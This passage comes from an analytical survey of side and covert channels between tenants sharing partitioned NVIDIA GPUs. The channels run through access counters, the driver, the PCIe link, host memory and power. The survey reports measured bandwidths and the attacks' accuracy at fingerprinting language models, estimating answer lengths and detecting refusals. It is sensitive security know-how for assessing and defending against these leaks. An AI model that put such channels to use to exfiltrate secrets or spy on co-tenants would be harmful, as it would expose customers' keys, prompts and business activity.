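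At 8,500 bits per second, a sender could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. Leaking the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about four weeks. Each bit also uses up 128 KB of fresh pages, so a gigabyte of them carries only one kilobyte of the message. To receive the whole model, the receiver would have to replace its pages repeatedly, and the reported speed doesn't include the time that takes.

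The researchers had exclusive use of their test machine, so these figures also exclude interference from other tenants. Another program that used CPU memory heavily could displace the receiver's counter while the sender was transmitting a 0, causing the receiver to read a 1.

### Where the driver loses time

The second channel would remain even if every instance had its own counters. All the containers on a Grace Hopper machine use the same NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the host's operating-system kernel. When a count reaches 256, the driver responds in stages:

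1. A short routine handles the interrupt, switches off further interrupts of the same kind and schedules the remaining work.
2. A longer routine empties the buffer of notices in batches.
3. For each notice, the driver works out which program's memory is involved, decides where the page should go, and orders the copy.
4. The driver clears the counters, switches the interrupt back on and checks for more notices.

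The stages run one after another, so a delay in any of them postpones the move. The longer routine uses the same work queue as the GPU's page faults, which occur when a program tries to use memory that the GPU can't yet access. If the driver is already handling a batch of another tenant's faults, the page has to wait. The migration may also have to wait for a lock held by an operation that is allocating or freeing memory. A lock limits which operations can use a piece of shared data at the same time.

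The spy measures this delay by continuing to read the page after the 256th read and counting the extra reads it makes before the page moves. On an idle machine the count is usually 20 to 30. A higher count means something held up the driver. Traffic on the link between the processors could also slow the copy, but the researchers found that the driver's queue and locks mattered far more.

For the covert channel, the sender moves its own pages, which keeps the driver busy and delays the receiver's page. This is simpler than finding matching counter sets, but only about half of the runs succeeded because the sender can't precisely control how long the driver stays busy.

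### Recognising programs from the delay

The driver channel is more useful for spying than for sending messages. Starting a GPU program, allocating memory and launching kernels all involve the driver, so a spy can observe a victim that never uses CPU memory from the GPU. The spy only needs to keep moving pages in its own instance and record the delays.

The researchers recorded 100 traces of each program and tested several classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the best average F1 score for each group. The last row comes from the counter channel.

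| Victim | What the spy measured | Length of a trace | Best F1 | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 sample programs for NVIDIA's CUDA | Driver delay | 8 seconds | 93.6% | 4% |
| 20 language models | Driver delay | 48 seconds | 93.7% | 5% |
| 25 CPU benchmarks | Driver delay | 45 seconds | 89.0% | 4% |
| 10 small numerical programs | Displaced counters | 50 seconds | 94.5% | 10% |

The language models were small public ones, including GPT-Neo 1.3B and Llama-3.2 1B. The attack seems to identify them mainly by their activity at startup. The researchers illustrate the differences between models with the part of the trace where the GPU program launches, and in a later test they classified models by the burst of activity during loading. A spy who arrived after a service had loaded its model would probably do worse, as with the TLB attack on machine-learning frameworks.

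In that later test, accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers moved from one provider to another. They trained a classifier on traces from CloudLab, a platform for computing research, and applied it to 400 traces from a Grace Hopper machine at Lambda, a commercial cloud provider. The two machines had different versions of the driver and of CUDA. These differences may not explain the whole fall, because the researchers also used a smaller set of features and a different classifier.

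Even 72% may be optimistic for a real attack. The researchers rescaled each machine's measurements separately to allow for differences between the machines. The Lambda traces gave them a balanced sample for this, with every model in equal numbers. A spy watching one customer run one model wouldn't have such a sample, and would first have to run a range of models on the same machine.

### Programs that never use the GPU

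The CPU benchmarks came from SPEC CPU2017, a standard collection of demanding programs such as compilers and video encoders. Seven of the programs appeared in two versions, which made the test harder. None of the benchmarks used the GPU, so if this result holds elsewhere, a tenant on Grace Hopper who uses only the CPU can still be exposed to a spy on the GPU.

The researchers' explanation for the delay doesn't show how a victim in another container could cause it. Before the driver can move a page, it has to read the memory map of the process that owns the page. Linux protects this map with a lock called mmap_lock, which gives priority to threads that need to change the map. A program that frees a lot of memory can therefore delay the migration of its own pages. But each process has its own map and lock, and the researchers attribute the delay to threads in the same process. The pages in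 the attack belong to the spy, whose lock is separate from the victim's.

The victim may instead compete with the driver for CPU time or memory bandwidth, or hold some other lock that all processes share. The researchers didn't run a control experiment to distinguish these causes or compare the attack with a simpler signal, such as the machine's overall CPU load. The score is good evidence that information crosses between tenants, but an operator can't tell from it what to separate. If the cause is CPU time, for instance, giving the driver and each tenant their own CPU cores might be enough.

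### Estimating the number of tokens

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a victim's model had processed. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 20 short prompts, one at a time. The answers were 9 to 128 tokens long, and the running time rose almost linearly with their length. The spy looked for a distinctive burst of delays at the end of each run and converted its position into a token count. The estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average.

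This is less precise than it could have been. The longest answers took about 40 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per token, so the spy had nearly 5,000 readings for every token. The memory-barrier attack usually found the exact number with only about 300 per token.

The average error of 4.6 tokens also seems to include a few large mistakes. The estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in answer length, which, for answers this varied, corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 13 tokens. This measure gives large errors extra weight, so it can be this far above the average only if most estimates were close and a few were far off.

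Two features of the experiment made the task easier. The training and test recordings apparently came from the same 20 prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles lengths absent from the training data. The burst at the end also seems to come from the GPU program shutting down. A commercial service normally keeps its model loaded between requests, so it wouldn't produce this burst after each answer, and the spy would need a fainter sign that an answer had finished.

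The conference's reviewers made a related criticism. They wrote that recovering a model's actual input or output would have made the paper stronger.

### Victims that use the counters

The counter channel can also work as a side channel, but only if the victim's GPU program repeatedly reads system-allocated CPU memory. Those reads make the spy's own counters disappear, which the spy can check. Most GPU programs copy their data into GPU memory at the start and work on it there. A language model that fits into its instance would therefore probably not affect the counters.

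The ten numerical programs in the test didn't use the counters either, until the researchers changed the programs to allocate memory with malloc. The spy then monitored all eight sets. It waited longer for each page so that a slow driver wouldn't look like a displaced counter, which reduced the readings to about 2,000 per set each second. The score of 94.5% shows that programs that use CPU memory in this way can have recognisable patterns, but not how many customers' programs do so. Scientific programs and graph analyses whose data don't fit on the GPU are the most likely to.

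### Which systems are exposed

PAGE404 assumes that each tenant has a container and a separate MIG instance, and that all the containers share one driver. The spy needs only ordinary user rights. This setup is the strictest separation available on Grace Hopper, because NVIDIA's vGPU software, which would give each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver, doesn't support Arm processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue.

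The attack is unlikely to work in this form on a GPU in an ordinary x86 server. Such a GPU has access counters too, but according to *Ember*, the driver doesn't move pages in response to them by default. The driver also discards the counters' notifications if the operating system uses 4 KB pages, as Linux normally does on x86. The Grace Hopper machines in the experiments used 64 KB pages.

On Grace Hopper, exposure depends on how the operator has configured the driver. In NUMA mode, the operating system treats GPU memory as part of the machine's general memory, and pages can move. In the newer Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) mode, NVIDIA's driver alone manages GPU memory. The GPU can still read system-allocated memory across the link, but NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms* states that these pages do not move. Both PAGE404 channels depend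 on the spy's pages moving, so neither should work as published under CDMM.

NVIDIA has made CDMM the default for systems that use its Kubernetes software, starting with driver 580.65.06, and for all machines of this type from driver R615. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) Whitepaper* (2025) lists MIG as unsupported in this mode and states that a future driver will support it. So in October 2025, an operator who wanted to partition the GPU with MIG had to use the mode in which pages move.

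That may have changed since. According to NVIDIA's *Mixed Coherency Environment*, part of the guide to its DGX Station computer, CDMM is the default for the GB300 in that machine, and NVIDIA also publishes instructions for using MIG on it. CDMM and MIG may now work together, but a customer should ask the operator which mode is on rather than infer it from the driver version.

CDMM stops the page moves, but tenants in containers still share the driver, so a spy might be able to time other requests to it, such as page faults. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that *MIGraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, Microarchitecture Security Conference 2027) demonstrates a leak through page faults between MIG instances, even when each instance belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

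A separate driver in each virtual machine would therefore not be a complete defence, perhaps because the machines still depend on the same host manager. Not every virtual GPU can produce such faults, though. NVIDIA's *Unified Virtual Memory (UVM)* restricts unified memory, which moves pages when the GPU faults on them, to virtual GPUs that occupy a whole GPU or MIG instance. If the attack relies on that feature, a tenant with an instance to itself could carry it out, but one sharing an instance with other virtual machines couldn't.

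## PCIe, host memory and power

Even if every tenant had a separate driver, tenants would still share hardware outside the GPU. On an ordinary x86 server, all the instances on a card exchange data with the CPU over one PCIe connection, use the same host memory and share the card's power limit. Heavy use of any of these by one tenant can slow another, but only PCIe has been used in a complete attack from one MIG instance on another.

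### Timing copies over PCIe

An attacker can detect traffic on a PCIe link by timing its own copies across it. In *LockedDown*, Side, Yao and Zhang (2022) repeatedly copied 32 KB from CPU memory to a GPU. The copies took longer when a program in another virtual machine was also copying data to that GPU.

The method relies on page-locked memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed physical address. Any CUDA program can request it. When a program copies data from ordinary memory, NVIDIA's software first moves the data into a page-locked buffer. On a Quadro RTX 6000, continuous copies from ordinary memory used only 4.6 of the link's theoretical 15.8 GB per second, too little to cause steady congestion. Direct copies from page-locked memory used 12.2 GB per second. Their timing varied by less than a microsecond, while the timing of copies from ordinary memory could vary by more than 100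 microseconds.

Side and colleagues built a covert channel between virtual machines that shared a GPU through time-sliced vGPU. The machines took turns on the SMs but not on the copy engines, so their transfers could still collide. The last column of the table lists capacities calculated from their results with the capacity formula. These may be slightly too high because Side and colleagues measured errors by edit distance.

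| GPU | Other activity | Speed (kilobits per second) | Error rate | Capacity (kilobits per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 6000 | None | 64 | 0.9% | 59 |
| RTX 6000 | Three machines train neural networks | 60 | 3.9% | 46 |
| RTX 6000 | A benchmark with heavy PCIe traffic | 88 | 15.7% | 33 |
| Tesla V100 | None | 20 | 0.3% | 19 |
| Tesla V100 | Three machines train neural networks | 18 | 4.1% | 14 |

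The third row shows a faster version of the channel, which reached 90 kilobits per second with 1.4% errors under lighter noise. Heavy traffic hardly changed its raw speed but cut its capacity by more than half.

The researchers also fingerprinted websites on desktop computers, with the spy running as an ordinary program on the victim's machine. They identified which of 100 sites was open in Chrome or Firefox with 84.4% to 95.2% accuracy, depending on the browser, operating system and GPU. The classifiers rarely worked outside the setting they were trained in. One that scored 95.2% on Chrome scored 3.7% on Firefox with the same GPU model and operating system. Random guessing would score 1%.

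Side and colleagues did not test MIG, which only two GPU models supported when they wrote their paper.

### PCIe between MIG instances

Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways* (2024), divided an A100 into seven instances and timed copies from the CPU to one of them. The copy time rose roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once. Each instance has its own copy engine, but all the engines share one PCIe link, and MIG does not reserve bandwidth on it for each instance. This contention is also a performance problem for operators, and *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) lists it among MIG's drawbacks.

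The researchers built a covert channel between two instances. The sender copied a block of data to send a 1 and waited to send a 0, while the receiver timed its own copies. The channel carried 93 bits per second with a 2.2% error rate using 64 MB blocks, and 6.8 kilobits per second with a 3.3% error rate using 2 MB blocks. The faster setting has a capacity of about 5.4 kilobits per second after accounting for errors, which is more than the memory-barrier channel achieved on an H100 but much less than the TLB channel achieved on an A100.

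Grace Hopper connects its CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe, but the GPU instances share that link too. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* that the smallest instance could copy only about 40 GB per second through its copy engine, roughly an eighth of the undivided GPU's rate. They expected tenants who copy data this way not to interfere with each other.

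A program can avoid the copy engine by accessing CPU memory directly from its SMs. Such a program could fill the whole link toward the CPU from the smallest instance, at about 340 GB per second. One small tenant could presumably delay the others this way, but Schieffer and colleagues measured only bandwidth and did not build a channel.

### When a model fits in GPU memory

Miao and colleagues also attacked a victim that didn't cooperate. The victim ran a language model in one instance, and the attacker, in another, identified which of twelve models it was with 93.75% accuracy, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Instead of timing copies, the attacker read a PCIe traffic counter every 20 milliseconds through NVIDIA's management library, which gives ordinary users information about the GPU. Blocking the counter would stop the attack as published, but not the covert channel. It is unclear how well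 an attacker could identify models across instances by timing alone.

The victim also had to use weight offloading, in which a program keeps some or all of a model's weights in CPU memory and sends them to the GPU as each layer needs them. This allows the program to run models too large to fit in GPU memory, but it produces heavy traffic between the CPU and GPU.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 2.6 GB. If it fits in its instance's memory, the weights cross the link once, when the program starts. After that, a 1,000-token prompt adds about 4 KB of traffic, at four bytes per token, and each token of the answer adds a few more bytes. If the program instead offloads all the weights to host memory, 2.6 GB crosses the link for every token it generates.

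If a model fits in GPU memory, its PCIe traffic would be very hard to detect by timing. In *LockedDown*, even a neighbour's continuous 4 KB copies had little effect on the timing of the attacker's page-locked copies. An attacker might still notice a model being loaded, or a training program that keeps fetching images from the CPU.

All twelve models in the test had fewer than 400 million parameters and would have fitted comfortably in a 10 GB instance, but the researchers chose to offload them. The 93.75% result shows that offloading produces recognisable traffic. It does not measure how many MIG customers use offloading.

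### Channels that researchers tested only under MPS

*Veiled Pathways* describes four other sources of leaks: the GPU's memory frequency and three engines that process video and images. It demonstrates all four only under MPS, which does not divide this hardware between programs.

| Shared resource | What the receiver measured | Separation between programs | Covert-channel speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
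| PCIe link | Time taken by its own copies | MIG instances | 93 bits to 6.8 kilobits per second |
| Memory frequency | Reported memory clock | MPS | 0.5 bits per second |
| Video encoder | Reported use | MPS | 0.5 bits per second |
| Video decoder | Reported use | MPS | 2 bits per second |
| JPEG engine | Reported use | MPS | 2 bits per second |

Miao and colleagues also checked video decoder use five times a second and could identify, with 89.17% accuracy, which of 40 websites with videos a user had open. MIG assigns decoders and JPEG engines to particular instances, so these results are not evidence of a leak between instances.

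It is harder to tell whether partitioning would stop a channel based on memory frequency. On an RTX 3080, launching even an empty kernel raised the memory clock from 405 to 9,251 MHz, and the sender encoded its message in how long the clock stayed high. The researchers argue that partitioning the memory would not stop this, since all the partitions can share one clock. But the RTX 3080 doesn't support MIG, and they did not test the channel on a GPU that does.

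### Separate GPUs with one memory controller

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the shared PCIe connection, but tenants on one server may still share host memory. Song and colleagues studied this arrangement in November 2026, with the attacker and victim on separate GPUs that did not use MIG and were not connected by NVLink.

The IOMMU, which translates host addresses for the GPU, caches recent translations and walks page tables in host memory when a translation is missing. On the researchers' workstation, the two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, each with its own translation cache, but one memory controller handled both sets of page tables and both tenants' data. A victim that writes to many different pages causes many page-table walks, which appear to compete with the attacker's reads at that controller.

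The attacker repeatedly reads its own host memory and watches for delays. With the victim's traffic held at 4 GB per second, the delay grew with the amount of memory that traffic covered, up to about 24 MB, and then levelled off. Almost all of the effect came from data moving from the GPU to the host. With traffic spread over 256 MB, writes to host memory slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while transfers in the other direction slowed them by less than one nanosecond.

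This direction matters for language models that offload their weights, because most of their traffic goes towards the GPU. One such victim received about 8 GB per second and sent about 1 GB per second. The victim slowed the attacker's reads by only about 6 nanoseconds, so the attacker had to combine many readings to detect it.

### Two controls on two machines

The main evidence for this explanation comes from two controls described earlier. Switching off address translation on the workstation removed the delay, and switching it back on restored the delay, which links the delay to translation. The GPUs had separate translation caches, so the victim could not have caused the delay by evicting the attacker's translations.

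In the other control, moving the victim's data to a different memory controller from the attacker's almost eliminated the delay. This shows that the tenants' traffic meets at the memory controller, because a delay caused by the victim's power use or general activity should have remained.

But the researchers ran the second control on a different machine, a server with two CPU sockets. They did not administer that server and couldn't switch off its address translation. They therefore have good evidence that translation matters on the workstation and that the memory controller matters on the server, but they haven't shown both effects on the same machine. Their attacks on output length and refusals also ran on the server, where competition between ordinary data transfers might explain some or all of the delay.

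### What the host-memory channel reveals

The covert channel ran at 20 bits per second, fast enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds. The sender's traffic slowed the receiver's measurements to about 340 per second, or 17 per bit. At 100 bits per second, the receiver had about three measurements per bit and got 9% of the bits wrong.

The attacker could also estimate the length of a language model's answers from how long the delays lasted. The estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means that both rank the answers in the same order. The attacker didn't necessarily know the exact number of tokens.

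The researchers had set the answer lengths in that test. When the model ended its own answers, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Both results exclude the failed runs described earlier, in which the attacker's software could not separate the requests. The software also merged requests that came a second or less apart, so the attack would not work on a service that handles many requests at once. The attack also required the host's memory to be under load, though the attacker could create that load.

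Answer length sometimes revealed whether a model had refused a request, because some models refuse in a sentence or two. Song and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%:

- With a small Qwen2.5 model, the attacker scored 95.5% on 44 prompts.
- A larger Qwen2.5 model gave scores of 65% and 82% in two runs, and the attack failed in a third.
- Llama-3.1 8B gave no reliable result, even though its refusals were much shorter than its answers.
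- Mistral-7B usually answered prompts that the researchers expected it to refuse, so there was almost nothing to detect.

The researchers could not detect the activity of a vLLM server that used LMCache to move its key-value cache to host memory, even when transfers to the host peaked at 8.47 GB per second. These transfers came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between.

Tests with artificial traffic suggest that the average transfer rate matters as well as burst length. The researchers detected no leak when transfers to the host averaged less than about 2 GB per second. A different serving program, SGLang, leaked on other hardware when they configured it to keep some of the model's weights in host memory. It sent about 6 GB per second to the host almost continuously, and the attacker's estimates of answer length had a correlation of 0.996 with the actual lengths.

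Song and colleagues did not test MIG. MIG instances on one card normally share both the IOMMU and the link, so they have more of the path to host memory in common than the tenants in this study did. MIG alone would probably not close the channel. In the study, placing tenants' data behind separate memory controllers nearly eliminated it.

### Seven training jobs and a 700-watt limit

A GPU throttles, or lowers its clock speed, when it reaches its power limit. Schieffer and colleagues ran a small language-model training job on a Grace Hopper machine, whose Hopper GPU has a limit of 700 watts. Alone on the undivided GPU, the job drew 500 to 650 watts and caused no throttling. Seven copies in separate MIG instances together exceeded 700 watts, and the GPU repeatedly throttled. Each instance had its own SMs and memory, but all seven shared the GPU's power limit, so the jobs could still slow each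 other down.

The result depends on the program, and it was the opposite for a quantum-computing simulation. Running alone on the whole GPU, the simulation reached the power limit, and the clock fell from 1,980 to as low as 1,815 MHz. Seven copies in separate instances drew at most 670 watts and caused no throttling, because each copy's small share of the memory bandwidth limited its speed.

Schieffer and colleagues call shared power "a side channel for interference", but they measured only power and clock speed. They did not try to send a message or identify a neighbour's program.

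However, a tenant could probably detect throttling. A drop from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz makes a 1-millisecond calculation take 1.09 milliseconds, and this 9% change is much larger than the 0.7% change the memory-barrier attack relies on. The tenant would have to time the calculation with something other than the GPU's cycle counter, which slows down too.

Learning anything useful from a change in clock speed would be harder. Throttling starts only when the tenants' combined power reaches the limit, so a neighbour's activity doesn't change the clock speed on a lightly loaded GPU. On a busy one, any of six other tenants may have caused the slowdown. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work that leaked data through the frequency of a GPU's cores at only 0.1 bits per second.

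### Reading the power meter

A spy that can read the GPU's power use directly doesn't need to rely on throttling. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports that under MIG, NVIDIA provides usage figures for each instance but a power figure only for the whole GPU. A tenant who can read that figure sees the combined power use of all tenants.

A tenant can't cleanly work out how much power others are using by subtracting its own draw from the GPU's total. When Vamja and colleagues ran two kinds of arithmetic at once, the GPU drew much less power than the sum of what each had seemed to need separately.

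In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used power and temperature readings to identify language models. They took about seven readings per second for two minutes and identified a model's family, out of four, with 89% accuracy on average. Half of the eight models came from one family, so always naming that family would have scored 50%.

The researchers describe an attacker and a victim in separate MIG instances, but they ran these tests on an A40, which doesn't support MIG. They simulated the other tenants by running other programs on the same GPU. After they reported the leak, NVIDIA told them that operators should disable such readings in security-sensitive settings, including MIG.

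We found no published attack that uses power readings or throttling to recover a victim's activity from another MIG instance, or to send messages between instances. Chaudhuri and colleagues state that an ordinary tenant can read the GPU's power sensor even under MIG, but they did not demonstrate this on a partitioned GPU. An operator can block those readings, but a tenant could still detect throttling by timing its own work.

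## Judging what a measured leak puts at risk

Researchers have sent data from one MIG instance to another through five shared resources: the last-level TLB, memory barriers, access counters, the driver and the PCIe link. The risk to a customer depends on what the customer needs to keep secret and how easily an attacker could meet the experiments' conditions.

The table compares the five. Gu and colleagues studied memory barriers, Nazaraliyev and colleagues the counters and the driver, and Miao and colleagues the PCIe link. The last row is for comparison, because Song and colleagues used separate GPUs without MIG. Each capacity comes from the formula given earlier and is the highest that the reported speeds and error rates allow.

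| Channel | GPUs tested | What spying requires | Capacity with a cooperating sender (kilobits per second) | What an unwilling victim revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-level TLB | A100, A30 (Ampere) | The victim is still loading | 30.8 | Which of 6 machine-learning frameworks, 100% |
| Memory barriers | H100, H200 (Hopper); covert channel also on Ampere | Frequent kernel launches; for lengths, one prompt at a time | 1.57 | Which of 20 language models, F1 94%; exact answer length, 97% |
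| Access counters | GH200 (Hopper) | Page migration is on; the victim's GPU program keeps reading CPU memory | 11.1 | Which of 10 modified programs, F1 94.5% |
| Driver delay | GH200 (Hopper) | Page migration is on; tenants share a driver | 6.1, in the half of runs that succeed | Which of 20 language models, F1 94%; answer length, off by 4.6 tokens on average; which of 25 CPU programs, F1 89% |
| PCIe link | A100 (Ampere) | The model's weights stay in CPU memory; the spy can read a traffic counter | 5.4 | Which of 12 language models, 94% |
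| Host memory | Separate Ada and Blackwell GPUs, no MIG | Same memory controller; sustained transfers to the host | 0.056 | Relative answer lengths; refusals by some models |

Capacity is a poor guide to what a spy can learn. The TLB channel has about twenty times the capacity of the memory-barrier channel, but an ordinary program hardly uses that TLB after loading, so a spy learns little from it. The memory-barrier channel is the slowest of the five, yet it gave the most precise estimates of answer length because language models launch kernels constantly. Capacity is the right comparison for a customer worried about hostile code inside its own instance, but a customer worried about a neighbour spying on it should compare the last column.

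### How long a secret takes to leak

To copy data over one of these channels, an attacker needs a program already running inside the victim's instance, with access to the secret, and a receiver elsewhere on the same GPU. The times below assume both are in place. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 1.12 trillion bits. Sending them at 30.8 kilobits per second would take about 14 months.

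| Secret | Size | TLB | Access counters | Memory barriers | Host memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.008 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Text of a 1,000-token prompt | 4 KB | 1 second | 3 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Adapter for a public model | 100 MB | 7 hours | 20 hours | 6 days | 5 months |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 14 months | 3 years | 23 years | 630 years |

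These are minimum times because they assume ideal error correction and no interruptions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains to adapt a public model to its own task. A plausible size for one is 100 MB.

The model in the last row is an unlikely victim because its 140 GB wouldn't fit on a whole 80 GB H100, let alone in one instance. Compressing it to four bits per parameter would shrink it to 35 GB and cut each transfer time by three-quarters. The transfer would still take three and a half months over the TLB and almost six years over memory barriers, and both programs would have to stay on the same GPU throughout.

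Large models are therefore fairly safe from these channels, but keys and text are not. Even the memory-barrier channel could carry more than 4,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each per day. Slowing the channels down wouldn't protect a key. To make a 256-bit key take a full day to leak, an operator would have to cut capacity to 0.003 bits per second, about 1/19,000 of the host-memory channel's capacity.

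The customers most at risk are those who block outgoing connections to contain code they don't fully trust. Where connections aren't blocked, such code could send data over the network instead of through the leak.

### What unwilling victims have revealed

None of the MIG experiments in the table recovered a key, a model's weights or the text of a prompt from a victim that did not cooperate. Gu and colleagues came closest to reading a prompt by identifying which of 20 known prompts a mixture-of-experts model was processing.

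MIGraine, the page-fault attack that Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite, could change this. Its full title includes the phrase "practical side-channel attacks", but they describe the attack in one sentence and don't say what it recovers. Anyone relying on the absence of stolen text or keys should check the MIGraine paper first.

Attackers have recovered more from GPUs without MIG. SPARLEAK recovered most of the words in a model's answers under favourable conditions, and Jin, Guo and Zhang located a hidden player in a game. SPARLEAK relied partly on the L2 cache, which MIG divides between instances. This division is probably one reason that attacks across instances have revealed less, and another is perhaps that few groups have tried them.

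The Hacker News (2026) reports that a different kind of attack, GPUBreach, extracted secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. GPUBreach relies on Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker uses the flipped bits to alter the GPU's page tables and gain access to memory that belongs to others.

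The Rowhammer attack breaks memory protection itself, so it isn't evidence that a timing channel can reveal keys. It also targets GDDR6 memory, whereas the A100 and H100 use HBM. For an operator whose cards use GDDR6, Rowhammer is a more urgent problem than the timing channel.

### What a model's name is worth

If 20 models are equally likely, learning which one a victim runs gives an attacker at most 4.3 bits of information. The value of that information depends on who the attacker is. A competitor might discover that a company is selling a public model under its own brand. Someone planning to manipulate the service could download the same model and practise on it in private.

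The model's name is of little use to an attacker if the company already publishes it. If the model is secret, the name is hard to learn, because the attacker has to run a model to record its traces.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that a model's name can reveal a system's purpose because companies often fine-tune models, or train them further, for a particular field. But fine-tuning usually leaves a model's structure unchanged, so a medical version would probably launch much the same kernels as the original. Their list of 20 models includes one such pair, Qwen3-0.6B and its French fine-tuned version, Luth-0.6B. The classifier's average F1 score of 93.7% doesn't show whether it could tell the two apart, since 50% on each of them and about 98.6% on the other 18 would give the same average.

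Recognising a program can also help an attacker choose a target. The researchers suggest that a spy could look for a workload likely to contain a secret, or combine CPU and GPU signals to refine a guess. This mainly helps an attacker who has a second, more precise attack to use once the right program starts.

### What an answer's length is worth

The PAGE404 experiment shows that an answer's length may reveal little about its prompt. Gemma 3 1B used 34 tokens to describe how a refrigerator works and 34 to state the Pythagorean theorem, taking 8.64 and 8.66 seconds. Four of the 20 answers stopped at the 128-token limit, so a spy with a perfect token count could not have distinguished the one about photosynthesis from the one responding to an instruction to reveal the system prompt, the hidden text that sets a model's behaviour.

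Length reveals more when a service gives only a few kinds of answer. Suppose a loan-screening tool replies "approved" in one word but explains each rejection in a paragraph. A neighbour who could estimate lengths would learn most of the decisions, though not whose applications they were. Song and colleagues exploited the same pattern to detect refusals.

Many measurements together can also reveal more than a single measurement. A competitor could add up token counts over a month to estimate how much business a service does. If a law firm's assistant is suddenly busy every night, the firm might be working on a deal. An attacker can draw both inferences without reading any text, but must know whose instance is on the same GPU.

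### Getting onto the right GPU

All five MIG channels require the attacker to have an instance on the victim's GPU. In the TLB attack, the researchers got three of their own accounts onto one GPU, but no MIG study described here measured how hard it is to share a GPU with a chosen stranger. For this, Nazaraliyev and colleagues rely on earlier research into placement in ordinary clouds.

A rough calculation suggests that random placement slows an attacker without stopping one. Suppose a provider assigns customers at random to 500 partitioned GPUs, and the victim's GPU always has a free instance. An attacker who rents ten instances on different GPUs has a 2% chance of sharing the victim's GPU. If the attacker replaces them with ten new ones each day, the chance of sharing it at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The chance is zero if the victim's GPU stays full.

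The attacker would also have to recognise the victim. This is easier if the victim runs a public service, since the attacker can send it requests and check whether GPU activity follows. An attacker who is willing to spy on any neighbour can skip this step.

The host-memory channel is less demanding. The attacker needs only a GPU whose host traffic goes through the same memory controller as the victim's, so renting a different GPU in the same server may be enough.

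### Batches, noise and another machine

Batching is probably the most effective obstacle that arises in normal use. When Song and colleagues had a model write only two answers at a time, their software detected just two periods of activity across 60 requests. A busy service therefore reveals much less about each user than a private assistant, although a spy may still recognise which model the service runs.

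Noise from other tenants hardly affected the TLB channel but weakened the memory-barrier channel, which would be weakest on a GPU with seven active instances. But Gu and colleagues argue that operators are more likely to create a few large instances, because splitting a GPU into seven leaves each instance very little memory. With fewer neighbours, a spy also has fewer tenants to consider as the cause of each delay.

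In the host-memory attack, extra load made the victim easier to detect. On an otherwise idle server, Song and colleagues detected the victim in none of 30 time windows, but they detected it in all 30 after the attacker added load of its own. Detection also depended on the victim's speed. A 7-billion-parameter model that took 1.3 seconds per token spread its transfers over so much time that detection was little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53.

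PAGE404 loses accuracy on another provider's machine, but an attacker can reduce this loss by renting a machine from the victim's provider and recording training traces there. Customers in containers on Grace Hopper also share the host's driver version. The attacker still has to guess which serving program the victim uses, because a classifier trained on one may fail on another.

### A dispute over severity

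NVIDIA said it did not treat the PAGE404 findings as a security issue because the leakage was coarse-grained and tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection. They added that on machines with several Grace Hopper modules, tenants could still affect each other through the driver and memory management.

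The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, because their attack relies on shared counters and a shared driver rather than traffic over the link. NVIDIA's statement is also ambiguous. If it refers to NVLink connections between GPUs, it doesn't apply to two tenants on one GPU. If it includes NVLink-C2C, the link to the CPU, then MIG tenants on Grace Hopper share that link.

NVIDIA's description of the leakage as coarse-grained is fair for the side channels, and the researchers use the same term for their own fingerprinting. But the description doesn't fit the covert channels, which can carry any data exactly. These channels matter to a customer who relies on isolation to contain hostile code, even though NVIDIA could reasonably reply that such code inside the customer's instance is already a serious breach.

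The two sides are partly answering different questions. The experiments show that MIG isolates tenants less completely than NVIDIA advertises, whatever the leaked information is worth, but not that a typical customer would suffer serious harm. NVIDIA's responses have also varied. It asked Gu and colleagues to keep the memory-barrier attack confidential for three months, although that attack also reveals mainly model names and lengths. A customer can't infer its own risk from whether a vendor calls something a security issue.

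### An internal cluster of trusted teams

Suppose a company divides its own H100s among research teams that can already see most of each other's work. A team that spied on its neighbour would learn a model's name and perhaps the length of some answers, but it could usually learn more by asking. Hostile code could reach one team's instance through a tampered library, but the company's network or shared storage would probably be an easier way out than the cache.

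The company should use MIG and share the GPUs. The known leaks don't justify giving each team its own.

Even within one company, a program that holds signing keys, or runs untrusted code without network access, should not share a GPU with a program that could receive its secrets. The same applies to teams that the law requires to keep their work apart, such as a bank's traders and the advisers working on a merger. For them, even knowing that the other team is unusually busy could be a problem.

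### A public cloud serving confidential prompts

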